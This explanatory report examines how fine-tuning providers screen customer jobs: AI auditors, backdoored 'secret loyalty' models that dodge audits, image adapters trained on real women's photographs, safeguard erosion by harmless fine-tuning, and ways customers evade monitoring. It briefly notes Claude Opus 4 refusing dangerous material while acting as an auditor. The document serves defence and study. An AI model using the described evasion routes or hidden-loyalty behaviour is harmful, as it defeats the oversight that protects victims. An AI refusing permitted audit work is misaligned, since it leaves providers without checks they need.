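Egler and colleagues don't consider the auditor ready for providers to use. They point out that with a detection rate of about 50 percent, people who mean harm would still often get through. If each attempt had an independent 56.2 percent chance of detection, a customer who submitted three jobs would get at least one past the auditor 82 percent of the time. A provider could close the account after the first detection, but only if it trusted a single flag enough to do so. The researchers also warn that a customer could write rows aimed at the auditor. Their own attempts to distract it failed, but they expect that someone more skilled might succeed.

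Results also depended on which model was the auditor. When limited to reading rows and asking questions, OpenAI's o3 caught 16.6 percent of harmful jobs and Claude Sonnet 4 caught 20.3 percent, both at a 1 percent false positive rate. Qwen 2.5 72B rarely gave harmless jobs high scores, but it failed to bring out the harmful behaviour. The more capable Claude Opus 4 was unusable because its safeguards made it refuse to work with some of the dangerous material.

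### Has newer work changed the picture?

There doesn't seem to be a direct replication with a 2026 auditor. A stronger model would probably be better at working out what a file is for and designing tests to match. It would also be better at finding real weaknesses in harmless models, so the false positive rate might not improve.

A second comparison also favours reading the data. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained Qwen2.5 models to encourage extreme acts in support of one politician, but only in narrow circumstances. They tried five ways of prompting the models to reveal this, and none worked unless the tester knew who the politician was. Even when the tester knew the name, direct questions succeeded only 7 to 17 percent of the time on the models trained on undiluted data. The testers didn't have the training file, which could have given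 them the name.

The researchers separately had Claude Haiku 4.5 read 100 random conversations from each of several training files and rate how worrying each one was. When 12.5 percent of a file was harmful, five of the seven conversations with the top rating came from the harmful part. At 6.25 percent, three of five did, and at 3.125 percent, one of three did. Lamerton and Roger argue that even one flagged conversation is enough to prompt an investigation.

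That is too optimistic for a provider that doesn't already know the file is bad. In each of the three samples, two harmless conversations also got the top rating, a rate of about 2 percent. If that rate held for other files, a sample of 100 conversations from an entirely harmless file would have an 87 percent chance of containing at least one with the top rating, so the provider would end up investigating most people with a large file. For a ten-row file, the chance of at least one top rating is about 18 percent.

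*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) describes an auditor that doesn't need the fine-tuning file. It compares how the original and tuned models rank the next token on a fixed list of candidate tasks. It can work with only the five most likely tokens at each position, but it assumes that the tampered task is on the list. An outside auditor has to guess which tasks to include, while a provider can at least start with those in the customer's file.

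The interpreter that Shenoy and colleagues built also works without the file. In 57.8 percent of runs on their nine models with innocuous-looking training data, it correctly reported that the model complied with harmful requests. That result isn't comparable to the 56.2 percent in the study by Egler and colleagues, because the 57.8 percent comes from runs that each allowed five guesses and has no matching false positive rate.

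### Looking inside the model as well

Egler and colleagues expected their auditor to improve if it could also examine the model's internals, and some evidence supports this. An abstract published by MATS, a research fellowship programme, reports that simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity detected encoded fine-tunes with more than 99 percent accuracy. The classifiers also worked on kinds of code that the researchers had excluded from the training data. Without such classifiers, an auditor has to learn the code before it can test an encoded fine-tune.

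*Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) uses the change in the model's weights instead. (SFT is supervised fine-tuning, the ordinary kind that trains on prompts and responses.) Its method, TRACE, relies on a bank of reference models whose training the researchers know. When harmful material made up 5 percent of the training objective, TRACE separated harmful models from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.995.

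The researchers also ran a harder test, training pairs of models on the same prompts, in the same order and with the same settings, but teaching one to comply with the harmful requests and the other to refuse them. TRACE separated these almost perfectly too, with an AUROC of 0.998 at the same 5 percent. An older method that also reads the weights scored only 0.566 on matched pairs like these.

These figures don't show that TRACE is better than the AI auditor, because TRACE was tested on different models and looked for a narrower kind of harm. AUROC is also a poor guide to performance at very low false positive rates. In Egler and colleagues' study, reading rows alone had a higher AUROC than using all six tools (0.849 against 0.811) but caught less than half as many harmful jobs at a 1 percent false positive rate.

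### Auditing a ten-row file

The study's smallest file, with ten examples, is the closest to the cases that worry providers most. In the audit the researchers quote, the auditor noticed that every example trained the model to obey without judging whether an instruction was appropriate. It then ran the harmful requests three times. The tuned model gave harmful answers 84 percent of the time under the file's own standing instructions and 10 percent under ordinary ones. The original model gave none, even under the file's instructions. The auditor scored the fine-tuning job 9 out of 10.

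This is a favourable case for combining the two checks, because a bad row can't be hidden among only ten and there are few features to test. The third run shows that the training caused the problem. Without it, the provider couldn't tell whether the standing instructions would have had the same effect on any model.

Auditing a very small fine-tuning job can cost more than the training itself. An audit that used only rows and questions took about 24 steps and several minutes. It cost about $1, less than 1 percent of the average $120 that the researchers paid OpenAI to train each model. But the ten-example job that Qi and colleagues ran in 2023 cost less than 20 cents, so auditing a similar job would cost at least five times as much as training it. Pooling ten audits would cost $10 or more, at least 50 times the training fee.

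## What can a provider tell from twenty photographs of one person?

An auditor who finds a strange instruction in a ten-row text file can try it on the fine-tuned model, but twenty photographs of a woman at parties, on a beach and at her desk contain no instructions to try. She may have uploaded them herself to get professional portraits, or a former partner may have copied them from her Instagram page. Either way, the provider would receive the same pictures and produce the same person-specific image model.

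### How an image model learns a face

An image generator learns to draw by removing noise from pictures. Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *What Lurks Within?*, set out the standard procedure. Training takes a photograph x₀ and mixes it with random noise ε:

noisy picture = √a · x₀ + √(1 − a) · ε

The number a falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as the noise increases. At a = 0.25, the photograph keeps half its strength and the noise has about 87 percent of its full strength. The model receives the noisy picture and its caption and predicts the noise. Training changes the weights to reduce the squared difference between the prediction and the noise that was added. To predict well on the woman's photographs, the model has to learn what she looks like.

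Twenty photographs can be enough because the original model has already learned from an enormous collection of images how faces, bodies, clothes and rooms look. It only has to learn what distinguishes this woman from other people. A made-up word in the prompt then produces her face, as it did for the dog that Ruiz and colleagues put on the Acropolis, and the model generates the rest of the picture using its earlier training. If the original model can generate naked people, a customer can therefore get a naked picture of a woman from photographs in which she is fully dressed.

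A moderation classifier would correctly pass a photograph of a woman at her desk, because the picture is harmless. The harm comes from a prompt the customer writes later and from using her photographs when she never agreed to it, and the provider can't see either in the photographs themselves.

### Illegal pictures and lawful ones

Data screening works much better on pictures that are illegal in themselves. A provider can compare each upload with digital fingerprints of known child-abuse images. The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) describes a similar search at the border, where officers can check a phone against a national database of millions of known images. The scan takes about 15 seconds, but it finds only images already in the database. A classifier can flag possible new abuse images, but reviewers still have to confirm the flags, as the early results from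 OpenAI's classifier showed.

Matching and classifiers don't help when the training pictures are lawful. According to the UK government, offenders adapt ordinary image models by training them on abuse imagery or on the likeness of a specific child. The tools could stop an upload of abuse imagery, but they would not flag twenty school photographs. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that traces child-abuse material online, found a web page with links to models of 128 named victims.

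New British rules on detection don't close this gap. *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (Martin, 2026) reports that large platforms will have to look for abuse images that have not been fingerprinted before, probably from February 2027. The duty covers only content that users share publicly, so it does not seem to apply to a customer's private training file. Even if it did, the school photographs would pass a check for abuse images.

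### Thirty-five thousand models of real people

The best evidence on how people use this technology comes from public download sites. Hawkins and colleagues searched Civitai, a site where users share image models, for models whose creators had tagged them "Celebrity". They found 34,439, which users had downloaded 14.9 million times since the site opened in November 2022. At least 80 percent of the models were LoRA adapters. Uploads jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released Flux, an open image model that is easy to adapt. They reached almost 2,400 in December 2024.

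Many of these people are not celebrities in the usual sense. More than 1,000 of the models were tagged for Instagram, and one of the people depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers there.

The researchers also examined 15,349 reasonably popular variants of Flux and Stable Diffusion, an older family of open models. These variants were hosted on Civitai and on Hugging Face, a general site for sharing AI models. The researchers judged from names and descriptions that 2,081 were meant to depict identifiable people, 96 percent of whom were women. That percentage covers only this smaller group, but the larger one looks similar, since 97 of its 100 most downloaded models depicted a woman.

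The often-quoted requirements of 20 images and 15 minutes are less certain. The number of images comes from model descriptions and a guide on Civitai, and the time from a video tutorial. Some of the most popular models used about 200 images. Hawkins and colleagues didn't measure how the likeness improves with more photographs, so a model made from 20 may be noticeably worse.

They also had no training images to examine, and for ethical reasons they didn't generate any pictures. They inferred each model's purpose from the text around it. Of the "Celebrity" models, 14.5 percent carried the tag "sexy", 0.2 percent "nude" and 0.1 percent "nsfw" (not safe for work). One creator wrote that the training pictures were explicit, while others asked users not to make explicit images. The tags are a rough guide, because Civitai's ban on sexual pictures of real people gave creators a reason to avoid the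 more explicit ones, and because someone might use "sexy" for an ordinary glamour shot.

A fine-tuning service would have even less information. People who share a model publicly want others to find it, so they give it a name, tags and sample pictures. A private customer can call the same model "project 4" and leave the description blank.

The figures also don't give a provider its base rate. Of the Flux adapters that the researchers counted on Civitai for December 2024, 44.3 percent depicted real people, but the count included only adapters that people had chosen to publish. A company that screens uploads and keeps the weights on its own machines will have different customers, including some who make portraits of themselves and have little reason to publish them.

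An account's pattern of uploads may be more useful than a single set of photographs. About 2,800 accounts had posted "Celebrity" models. Half of them had posted only one, but one account had posted 975. Twenty photographs of one woman are unremarkable, but a provider has reason to question an account that uploads photographs of a different woman every day. The reason could still be innocent, since a portrait studio would do the same.

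### Rules about consent

A provider can't tell from the photographs whether the woman in them agreed, but it can ask her. This makes consent easier to check than a customer's purpose usually is, since the provider doesn't have to rely on the customer's word.

Hugging Face and Civitai had different rules on consent when Hawkins and colleagues examined them, around the end of 2024. Hugging Face banned content published "without the explicit consent of the people represented". Civitai banned suggestive portrayals of real people and said it didn't condone depicting people in ways they hadn't agreed to, but it didn't explicitly forbid a model of someone who had never been asked. A model didn't strictly break Civitai's rules as long as the sample pictures on its page weren't suggestive, even if users later made explicit pictures with it on their own computers.

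| | Hugging Face | Civitai |
|---|---|---|
| Models of real people without consent | Banned | Not explicitly banned |
| Sexual pictures of real people | Banned without consent | Banned |
| Flux and Stable Diffusion variants examined | 5,158 | 10,191 |
| Variants that depicted identifiable people | 197 (3.8%) | 1,884 (18.5%) |

Hugging Face, the stricter site, had far fewer of these models, but its rule may not be the reason. Civitai is mainly for image-making hobbyists, and the researchers counted only adapters there. Hugging Face also seemed to act mostly after complaints. None of the model descriptions the researchers examined mentioned the depicted person's consent, so all 197 models on Hugging Face probably broke its policy.

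Civitai's ban on photorealistic depictions of children seemed to work better. The researchers found no models that openly offered them. Civitai reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child-abuse imagery and removing another five to ten models a month. A moderator can often tell from a picture that it shows a child, but not whether an adult agreed to be in it.

### What a consent check could establish

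Hawkins and colleagues recommend that sites require evidence of consent before hosting a model of a real person. A fine-tuning service could ask for the same evidence before training, though what it learned from that evidence would depend on the kind provided.

A tick-box proves very little, because a former partner with harmful intent can tick it too. But a user who has ticked it can't credibly claim not to have known the rule, which may make it easier to close the account later.

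A live selfie is stronger evidence. The provider asks the customer to turn their head in front of a camera and compares their face with the training photographs. A match shows that the person in the photographs was probably present and took part. This check works best for people who want portraits of themselves.

Suppose 1,000 customers each upload photographs of one person. Of these customers, 700 are the person in the pictures, 250 have that person's permission, and 50 don't. Suppose also that 95 percent of the 700 pass the selfie check, as do 2 percent of the others, through error or trickery. Then 671 customers pass, only one of whom lacks permission, and 329 fail, of whom 49 lack permission. These numbers are invented, but they show that a pass would be very reassuring and a failure would not be good evidence of bad intent. About 85 percent of those who failed would be honest, such as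 a film company with an actor's agreement or someone with a broken camera.

For the 329, the provider could contact the person in the photographs directly. It would need contact details that didn't come from the customer, because the former partner could supply a second email address of his own. An actor's agent is easy to find, but a private individual may not be, so the provider might have to turn away some honest customers.

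A woman who agrees to a model of herself for her company's advertisements has not agreed to explicit pictures, so the provider would need to record what she agreed to and compare it with later prompts. If the customer can download the adapter, the provider can't see those prompts. A selfie check requires the provider to handle face data from every customer, most of whom have done nothing wrong. A child can also pass a selfie check without being able to give meaningful consent, so a provider should never approve photographs of a child on the basis of a selfie check alone.

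### Do harmless pictures weaken an image model's safeguards?

Because the photographs add only the face, a provider could try to prevent the harm by starting from a model that can't draw nudity. Developers have several methods for removing a model's ability to draw a subject. But even harmless fine-tuning can weaken the safeguards of language models and of some image models.

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with Stable Diffusion 1.4 in *Safety Alignment Backfires*. They suppressed nudity with two removal methods, ESD and SDD, then fine-tuned the models on three sets of cartoon pictures. One set showed Pokémon and another showed characters from the Japanese series *Naruto*. The third came from Danbooru, an anime picture site, and was closer to the boundary between safe and unsafe, though the researchers had checked that none of the pictures overtly exposed body parts. They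 then prompted each model for nudity, directly or indirectly, and used a detector to count the pictures with exposed body parts.

| Removal method and type of training | Before fine-tuning | After Pokémon | After *Naruto* | After Danbooru |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD, all weights | 11.5% | 17.8% | 24.3% | 40.0% |
| ESD, adapters | 4.5% | 12.0% | 14.0% | 25.3% |
| SDD, all weights | 4.3% | 14.8% | 21.8% | 37.8% |
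| SDD, adapters | 3.7% | 21.3% | 27.5% | 38.5% |

Without any removal, the rate was 56.5 percent. The cartoons therefore brought back a large part of the suppressed behaviour, and the effect was larger when the pictures were closer to the suppressed subject. Beach photographs might bring back more of it than office portraits for the same reason, but the researchers didn't test photographs of people.

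The researchers trained on sets of 5 to 848 Pokémon pictures. Smaller sets weakened the safeguards quickly, but the effect then levelled off, and larger sets weakened them more in the end.

The researchers' explanation is that the new training partly teaches the model to reverse its safety training. They tested this with five photographs of a pair of sneakers. They attached a safety adapter to the model, trained a second adapter on the photographs, and then removed the safety adapter. After that, 62 percent of the model's pictures were harmful, compared with 32 percent when they trained the second adapter without the safety adapter. The photographs were the same both times, so the extra harm must have come from training alongside the safety adapter. This is good evidence about the cause, but it doesn't show how often the model would have produced harmful pictures with both adapters attached.

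The explanation suggests a simple remedy, in which the provider detaches the safety adapter, trains the customer's adapter, and then puts the safety adapter back. With SDD, this left the rate of exposed body parts between 1.5 and 2.3 percent on the three collections, lower than before fine-tuning. With ESD, the rates were 2.5, 7.3 and 8.5 percent, compared with 4.5 percent before fine-tuning.

### Adapters usually do less damage

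In the same study, Kim and colleagues built the safeguard into all the model's weights and then trained only an adapter on the Pokémon pictures. The safeguard survived. A classifier judged 9.2 percent of the model's pictures unsafe before fine-tuning and 8.9 percent after. This combination matters more to providers than the others because they could easily offer fine-tuning this way, keeping one safety-trained model unchanged and training a small adapter for each customer.

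A larger comparison points in the same direction. Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025), in *SPQR*, tested 11 removal methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5, mostly with everyday photographs and captions. They scored how well each safeguard survived:

R = 1 / (1 + e^Δ)

Here Δ is the change in the percentage of harmful pictures. A score of 0.5 means no change, and a higher score means the model became safer. After adapter training, nine of the 11 methods scored above 0.5, and ESD scored 0.95. After training of all the weights, seven methods scored above 0.5. When the captions were in Arabic, French, Spanish or Hindi, the number fell to five.

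The formula makes small changes look large. The worst score after adapter training was 0.087, for a method called AdvUnlearn. Under the formula as written, that score corresponds to a rise of about 2.4 percentage points, from roughly 10.6 to 13.0 percent harmful pictures. Alam and colleagues describe a general collapse of safety, which seems too strong for changes of this size. They are more convincing when they warn that customers may not notice the change, because picture quality improved for every method after fine-tuning.

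Their datasets had between 1,000 and 50,000 pictures, so they don't show what training on twenty portraits would do. These findings and the results for cartoons suggest that a provider can manage accidental weakening of safeguards if it trains only adapters on a well-protected model. The problem doesn't arise with an unprotected model, which has no safeguards to weaken.

Fine-tuning can also bring back behaviour that developers seem to have trained out of newer models. Before fine-tuning, Flux drew an artist's signature in 3 percent of pictures when the prompt asked for one. After 2,000 steps on Pokémon pictures, none of which had a signature, it drew one in 25 percent. Kim and colleagues also show examples of Flux drawing more nudity after 1,500 steps, but they don't report a rate.

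### Testing the finished model with prompts

The direct way to check an image model is to prompt it for prohibited pictures and count how many it produces. But if the model was fine-tuned on photographs of one woman, prompting it for a nude picture of her could create the picture that the check is meant to prevent. The provider can instead leave out the word that makes the model draw her face and prompt for "a person". That would show whether the model still avoids producing nudity, without using her likeness.

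The provider also needs a reliable judge. Alam and colleagues compared their automated judge, which combines two detectors, with the majority view of three people on 250 pictures. It wrongly flagged 10 percent of the safe pictures and missed 11 percent of the unsafe ones. At that error rate, a harmless model might produce ten flagged pictures from 100 prompts, so the provider has to compare the results with the original model's, as it does with text.

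A site that hosts other people's models has a harder problem, because it may not know which word makes a model generate the person's face. Yuan and colleagues looked at about 100,000 adapters on Civitai and found that most didn't list one, so they developed a method to detect whether a model has learned a particular person. The method requires neither the word nor a generated picture.

### Finding a face without drawing it

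The method, called PAIA, uses the noise prediction from training. The auditor needs about ten photographs of the person and a copy of the original model. It adds noise to each photograph, asks both models to predict that noise, and calculates

(tuned model's error)² − (original model's error)²

If the tuned model has learned this woman's face, it should have an unusual advantage on her photographs, and the measured difference should be lower for them than for pictures of other people. The auditor first measures this difference on 100 or more unrelated pictures, then uses a standard outlier-detection program to decide whether her results are abnormal.

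The prediction depends on the prompt, so a wrong caption can spoil it. Yuan and colleagues found that the prompt matters most when the picture is very noisy and much less once it has taken shape. So they replaced the layers that connect the prompt to the picture with the original model's versions for the noisier half of the process. The method then worked almost as well with captions written by another AI model as with the real ones.

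The researchers tested PAIA on 50 models, each trained on roughly ten photographs of one celebrity, so the results apply to very small datasets. PAIA was right 92 percent of the time: it correctly identified 47 of the 50 people and made five false matches in 50 comparisons with other people. The best alternative, which searched for effective prompts and then classified the pictures they produced, was right 75 percent of the time and took about 19 minutes per person. PAIA took eight minutes, or under one minute once it had measured the unrelated pictures for that model. Its accuracy was 94 percent when the researchers had trained the models to respond to an unrelated word.

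On 174 celebrity models from Civitai, the method recognised 93.1 percent of the people and made false matches in about 5.2 percent of comparisons. That is impressive for models made by strangers, but the method would be hard to use for a large search. Suppose a woman gives Civitai ten photographs of herself and asks it to find any models of her among the 34,439 tagged "Celebrity". At that error rate, the search would return about 1,800 false matches. At 54 seconds per model, it would take about 22 days on one machine, even with the unrelated pictures already measured. Many of the method's mistakes involved closely related subjects, so it might also confuse her with her sister.

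A fine-tuning service would gain less from PAIA than a hosting site, because it already has the training photographs and knows whose face the model has learned. It could still use PAIA to check models that customers bring from elsewhere. Yuan and colleagues tested PAIA only on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a single adapter, and they did not test it on models whose makers had tried to hide a face.

### Reading a small file directly

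*Detecting Malicious Concepts Without Image Generation in AI-Generated Content (AIGC)* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) presents Concept QuickLook, a tool that doesn't run the image model at all. It examines the files produced by a technique called textual inversion, which leaves the image model's weights unchanged and learns a short list of numbers that acts as the meaning of a new word. The researchers made such files from as few as four pictures.

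The researchers collected 800 files, labelled each by the kind of picture it produced, and trained a model to place files with the same label close together. Given a new file, the tool reports a broad category such as "dog", "car", "person" or "NSFW". A site can compare this category with the uploader's description and investigate if, for example, the tool classifies a file described as a toy as gore. The check takes 1.5 seconds, compared with 15 seconds for generating pictures and looking at them.

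The tool's reported accuracy is 97.8 percent, falling to 77.5 percent on new data. The higher figure is inconsistent with the tool's error rates. It wrongly flagged 11.3 percent of harmless files and missed 20.1 percent of harmful ones, so its accuracy could not exceed 88.7 percent on any mix of the two. The accuracy figure may measure something else, such as whether the tool chose the right category. The error rates are more useful to a provider. With those rates, if one file in 100 were harmful, only about 7 percent of the flags would be correct.

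The harmful examples were also narrow. They made up 15 percent of the collection, and the researchers had created two thirds of them from public collections of gore. The tool can't read LoRA adapters, so it can't check at least 80 percent of the "Celebrity" models on Civitai. If someone gave it a file made from the woman's photographs, the correct output would be "person" whether or not she had agreed.

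### When a failed test would be a crime

A provider can test a language model by asking it to write a scam and then deleting the answer. But if the provider tests an image model by asking for child-abuse imagery and the safeguards fail, it has created an illegal picture. The test is meant to find out whether the safeguards work, so the provider can't know beforehand whether this will happen.

PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI-generated child abuse material* (2025) reports that developers in Britain risked criminal liability for making and possessing child abuse images, even when they were testing a model's safety. As a result, developers could not find out when their safeguards failed or check whether a repair had worked, according to an explanatory document published by the UK Parliament.

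The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on 29 April 2026, provides a way around this by letting ministers make regulations that give authorised testers a defence. According to the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, ministers will be able to designate AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as testers. An earlier version of the power covered only investigating tools for generating child-abuse images. The government then widened it, and *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025) lists extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images among the material it should cover. The wider version could therefore also help a provider test whether a model will generate nude images of a real adult.

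The Act allows a provider to test only if it is authorised under the regulations. Without authorisation, generating illegal pictures is legally risky, even with good intentions. A company that works in several countries would also have to consider the law in each of them.

The same Act creates an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying a tool for generating child-abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The tool can be a program, electronic information or a service, which is broad enough to include an adapter. The law firm DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) notes that only some parts of the Act came into force on 29 June. The official text of 25 August listed this offence as not yet in force.

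The UK government says that the offence will not criminalise AI developers and is aimed at people who deliberately optimise models for abuse. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also protects an internet service that unknowingly stores such a tool for a user and removes it promptly on finding out. That protection fits a site like Civitai, where users upload finished models, better than it fits a fine-tuning service, where the customer provides only photographs and the provider's own machines make the adapter. A separate defence covers people who possess or supply a tool without knowing what it is or having cause to suspect it, but it doesn't mention making or adapting one. A provider that trained an innocent-looking job would presumably argue that it had not adapted anything "for use for" creating abuse images, and a court might well agree.

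Methods that don't generate pictures still face part of the legal problem. PAIA needs sample pictures of the content it is meant to detect, and Concept QuickLook needs labelled examples of harmful files. Without authorisation, a provider can't lawfully collect abuse images for either purpose.

A provider can still test a model's lawful abilities and infer its risks from them. Image models combine things they have learned separately, so a model that readily draws naked adults is dangerous to train on photographs of a child. The provider can test for this ability without making illegal pictures, and can then refuse to train that model on any child's photographs, even for a parent who only wants birthday cards.

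## What can a provider do when both checks leave doubt?

The fraudster who trains a model on a bank's genuine letters would pass both a reading of the file and a test of the model. Other customers will upload files that look odd but break no rule. Besides accepting or rejecting such jobs outright, a provider can train the model more cautiously, watch how the customer uses it, or find out more about the customer first.

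### Training the model more cautiously

The provider usually runs the training, so it can add examples to the customer's file or change the training formula. According to *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, any such change should keep the model safe and let it do the customer's task about as well as it would have without the change.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared five kinds of changes to training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 5,400 rows of insecure code, or of subtly harmful legal, medical or security advice, then asked it general questions. Mixing well-chosen safe examples into the training data gave the best results overall.

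To choose the examples, the provider first deliberately trains a few misaligned models on data unrelated to the customer's. It then takes a large collection of ordinary requests with good answers and measures how well each model predicts each answer. If L is the average of −log p over the answer's tokens, the answer's score is

score = (average L of the misaligned models − L of the original model) ÷ (L of the original model + a small constant)

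If L is 1.0 for the original model and averages 1.5 for the misaligned ones, the score is 0.5, ignoring the constant. An answer that is equally likely under all the models scores 0. A high score therefore marks an answer that a misaligned model would be unlikely to give, and training on it counters misalignment. The researchers removed refusals because training on them had made the model write more incoherent answers. They spread the chosen examples through the customer's data, adding 5 percent to its size.

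The table shows averages over the four harmful datasets. The last column comes from a separate test of usefulness, in which the model had to learn arithmetic with the meanings of signs such as plus and minus swapped.

| Change to training | Misaligned answers to general questions | Misaligned answers in the training subject | Correct answers in swapped arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 37.7% |
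| Penalty for moving away from the original model | 1.6% | 19.2% | 0% |
| Adding an "evil" direction during training | 0.8% | 22.8% | 39.2% |
| Instruction to be evil during training | 11.5% | 34.6% | 38.4% |
| Random safe examples | 2.2% | 35.5% | 38.2% |
| Chosen safe examples | 1.0% | 36.3% | 38.5% |

The penalty in the second row grows as the model's predictions on the customer's data move away from the original model's. It prevented most of the misalignment, but it also stopped the model from learning the swapped arithmetic, which requires very different predictions. Customers with unusual tasks are therefore the most likely to be affected. The penalty did not lower the score on a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese, where the model scored 44.6 percent with it and 41.6 percent without.

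The third method adds a persona vector for evil to the model's hidden states during training and removes it afterwards. The model can then fit the bad rows without its weights moving in that direction. This method worked best against misalignment but failed badly with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers instead of showing it examples. A smaller Qwen model's maths accuracy rose from 66.3 to 90.7 percent with ordinary reinforcement learning, but fell to 38.3 percent with the vector at the same strength. Concept ablation fine-tuning, another technique from 2025 that Kaczér and colleagues didn't test, removes unwanted directions from the hidden states during training so that the model can't rely on them.

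The chosen safe examples almost eliminated the side effects, but the model still learned to write insecure code or give reckless medical advice. The researchers wanted this, because a provider might have to allow a narrow task that looks bad out of context. The method protects a careless customer, or one whose data someone has tampered with, from unexpected behaviour outside that task, but it does not stop a customer who wants the model to learn what is in the file. Honest customers lose little, since the extra examples add about 5 percent to the cost of training. The table reports only one training run for each method and dataset, so small differences between the methods mean little.

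None of this was tested on very small datasets. For a ten-row file, adding five percent safe examples would mean adding half a row. A provider could easily add ten instead, but it would probably want them to include refusals, because the main danger with such a file is that the model stops refusing harmful requests. The earlier results are encouraging for files of 100 rows. Guo and colleagues restored a model's refusals with ten safety examples, and limiting how much training could change the first five tokens of each answer kept Llama 2 mostly safe even when all 100 rows were harmful.

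Some services leave the provider less room to intervene. Customers of Thinking Machines Lab's Tinker write their own training programs and choose the loss function, so the company couldn't add a penalty or extra examples without interfering with the service it sells.

### Watching how the customer uses the model

The fraudster's training file contains only a bank's ordinary letters, but the prompts sent to the fine-tuned model may reveal the plan. A provider can filter the prompts and answers one at a time, or look for patterns across them. One letter asking somebody to ring about their account is unremarkable, but three hundred letters in the names of different banks, all with the same phone number, are suspicious.

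Filters also interrupt honest customers. If a filter wrongly flags one harmless prompt in 1,000, a business that sends 100,000 prompts a month will get about 100 false flags, so the provider can't reasonably close an account over a single flag. Patterns across prompts are better evidence, but to find them the provider has to keep a record of earlier prompts, which many businesses don't want.

OpenAI promises some business customers zero data retention, meaning it doesn't keep their prompts or the model's answers after processing a request. Its safety systems for these customers have judged each interaction separately. OpenAI acknowledged in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (19 August 2026) that harmful intentions often "become clear only when multiple interactions are viewed together". It announced Private Safety Processing, a system meant to find such patterns without letting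 its staff read the content.

The records stay on machines the customer controls. OpenAI is also developing a version that stores them on its own machines, encrypted with keys only the customer holds. Automated systems examine related interactions, and OpenAI's staff see only the type of activity and how severe it seems. The exception is images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which OpenAI keeps for people to review because the law requires it to report such material.

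According to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a summary of OpenAI's customer guide by the consultancy Convective, the rollout began on 22 September. When a classifier flags an interaction or the system samples one, the system writes an encrypted copy to the customer's storage, and the customer must keep it for 30 days.

OpenAI's announcement gives no detection rate or false positive rate. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* pointed out before the rollout that outsiders couldn't check that the system traces patterns without anyone at OpenAI reading them. The announcement is about OpenAI's most advanced models and doesn't mention fine-tuned ones.

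Even if the system works as described, an alert labelled "fraud" could come from a fraudster or from a bank's fraud-prevention team, and OpenAI's staff can't read the prompts to find out which. They can ask the customer to share the records, but the customer can refuse. Suppose 80 percent of honest teams would share them but only 10 percent of fraudsters would. Among the 5 fraudsters and 10 honest teams with scam-writing files in the earlier example, 4.5 fraudsters and 2 honest teams would refuse, on average. A refusal would therefore raise the chance that the customer is a fraudster from 33 to 69 percent, which justifies more questions but hardly a permanent ban. A bank could have good reasons to refuse, including promises to its own customers.

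Anthropic chose the opposite trade-off in June 2026. Business customers who wanted to use its strongest models, which then included Fable 5 and Mythos 5, had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). The American Bazaar's *OpenAI unveils new safety system to prevent misuse of customer data* (2026) reports that Anthropic said only a small group of approved reviewers could read the data and a tamper-proof log recorded every review. Such a reviewer could often tell the bank from the fraudster. But the policy worried companies that handle sensitive data, and Anthropic later said it would let some of them keep the records on their own servers.

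All these arrangements require prompts to pass through the provider's systems, so they stop working once a customer downloads an adapter and runs it elsewhere. Downloading also weakens the protections added in training. Kaczér and colleagues cite evidence that misalignment held back by a penalty returns after a little more training without the penalty. A careful fraudster can also defeat monitoring without downloading anything, by asking for letters with a blank where the phone number goes.

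### Checking the customer

Identity checks matter most when someone tries repeatedly. A customer who can open a new account after every detection would have an 82 percent chance, as calculated earlier, of getting at least one of three harmful jobs past Egler and colleagues' auditor. If the provider can recognise and ban the customer after the first detection, the chance falls to 44 percent, because the first job would have to get past the auditor. But if harmful jobs are rare, most of the auditor's flags would be wrong, so a human would have to investigate before the provider banned anyone by name.

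Thinking Machines Lab's Tinker service shows how little vetting a customer may face. When the company launched Tinker in 2025, only approved users could access it, according to BGR's *Tinker Is Thinking Machines Lab's First AI Product*. A waiting list can manage demand as well as risk, so this doesn't show that the company was screening for dangerous customers. Tinker became generally available on 12 December of that year, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The company's announcement, Thinking Machines' *Tinker*, says "Everybody can use Tinker now".

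Thinking Machines Lab's service terms mostly rely on what customers say about themselves. Customers must give accurate account details and confirm that they are not on American sanctions lists and that their fine-tuning is lawful. They may not hide their identity or misrepresent whom they work for. The terms don't require an identity document or a description of the project. The company may carry out checks that it doesn't publish, but anyone willing to lie could meet the written conditions.

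The terms are more useful once something has gone wrong. The company can suspend a customer immediately if it reasonably decides that the use could be fraudulent, pose a security risk or expose somebody to liability. Customers must also cover the company's costs if their fine-tuning leads to a legal claim. This could matter if a customer deliberately produces harmful answers on the provider's machines to get the provider into legal trouble, as *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses* describes. But the contract only shifts the cost of harm, and a fraudster who signed up under a false name won't pay it.

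In another clause, the company promises not to use customers' data to develop or improve its technologies. This reassures businesses with confidential files, but it would presumably also stop the company from training a better screening classifier on suspicious files.

A stated purpose is weak evidence when the customer gives it, but the provider can later compare it with how the model is used. If a customer says that a model will write labels for a museum and then uses it to write to bank customers, the provider can ask about the difference. For photographs, the provider can check consent with the person pictured. An honest customer could describe a project in a minute, while an identity check takes longer and excludes people who lack the right documents or have good reason to stay anonymous. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how many harmful fine-tuning customers either check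 stops.

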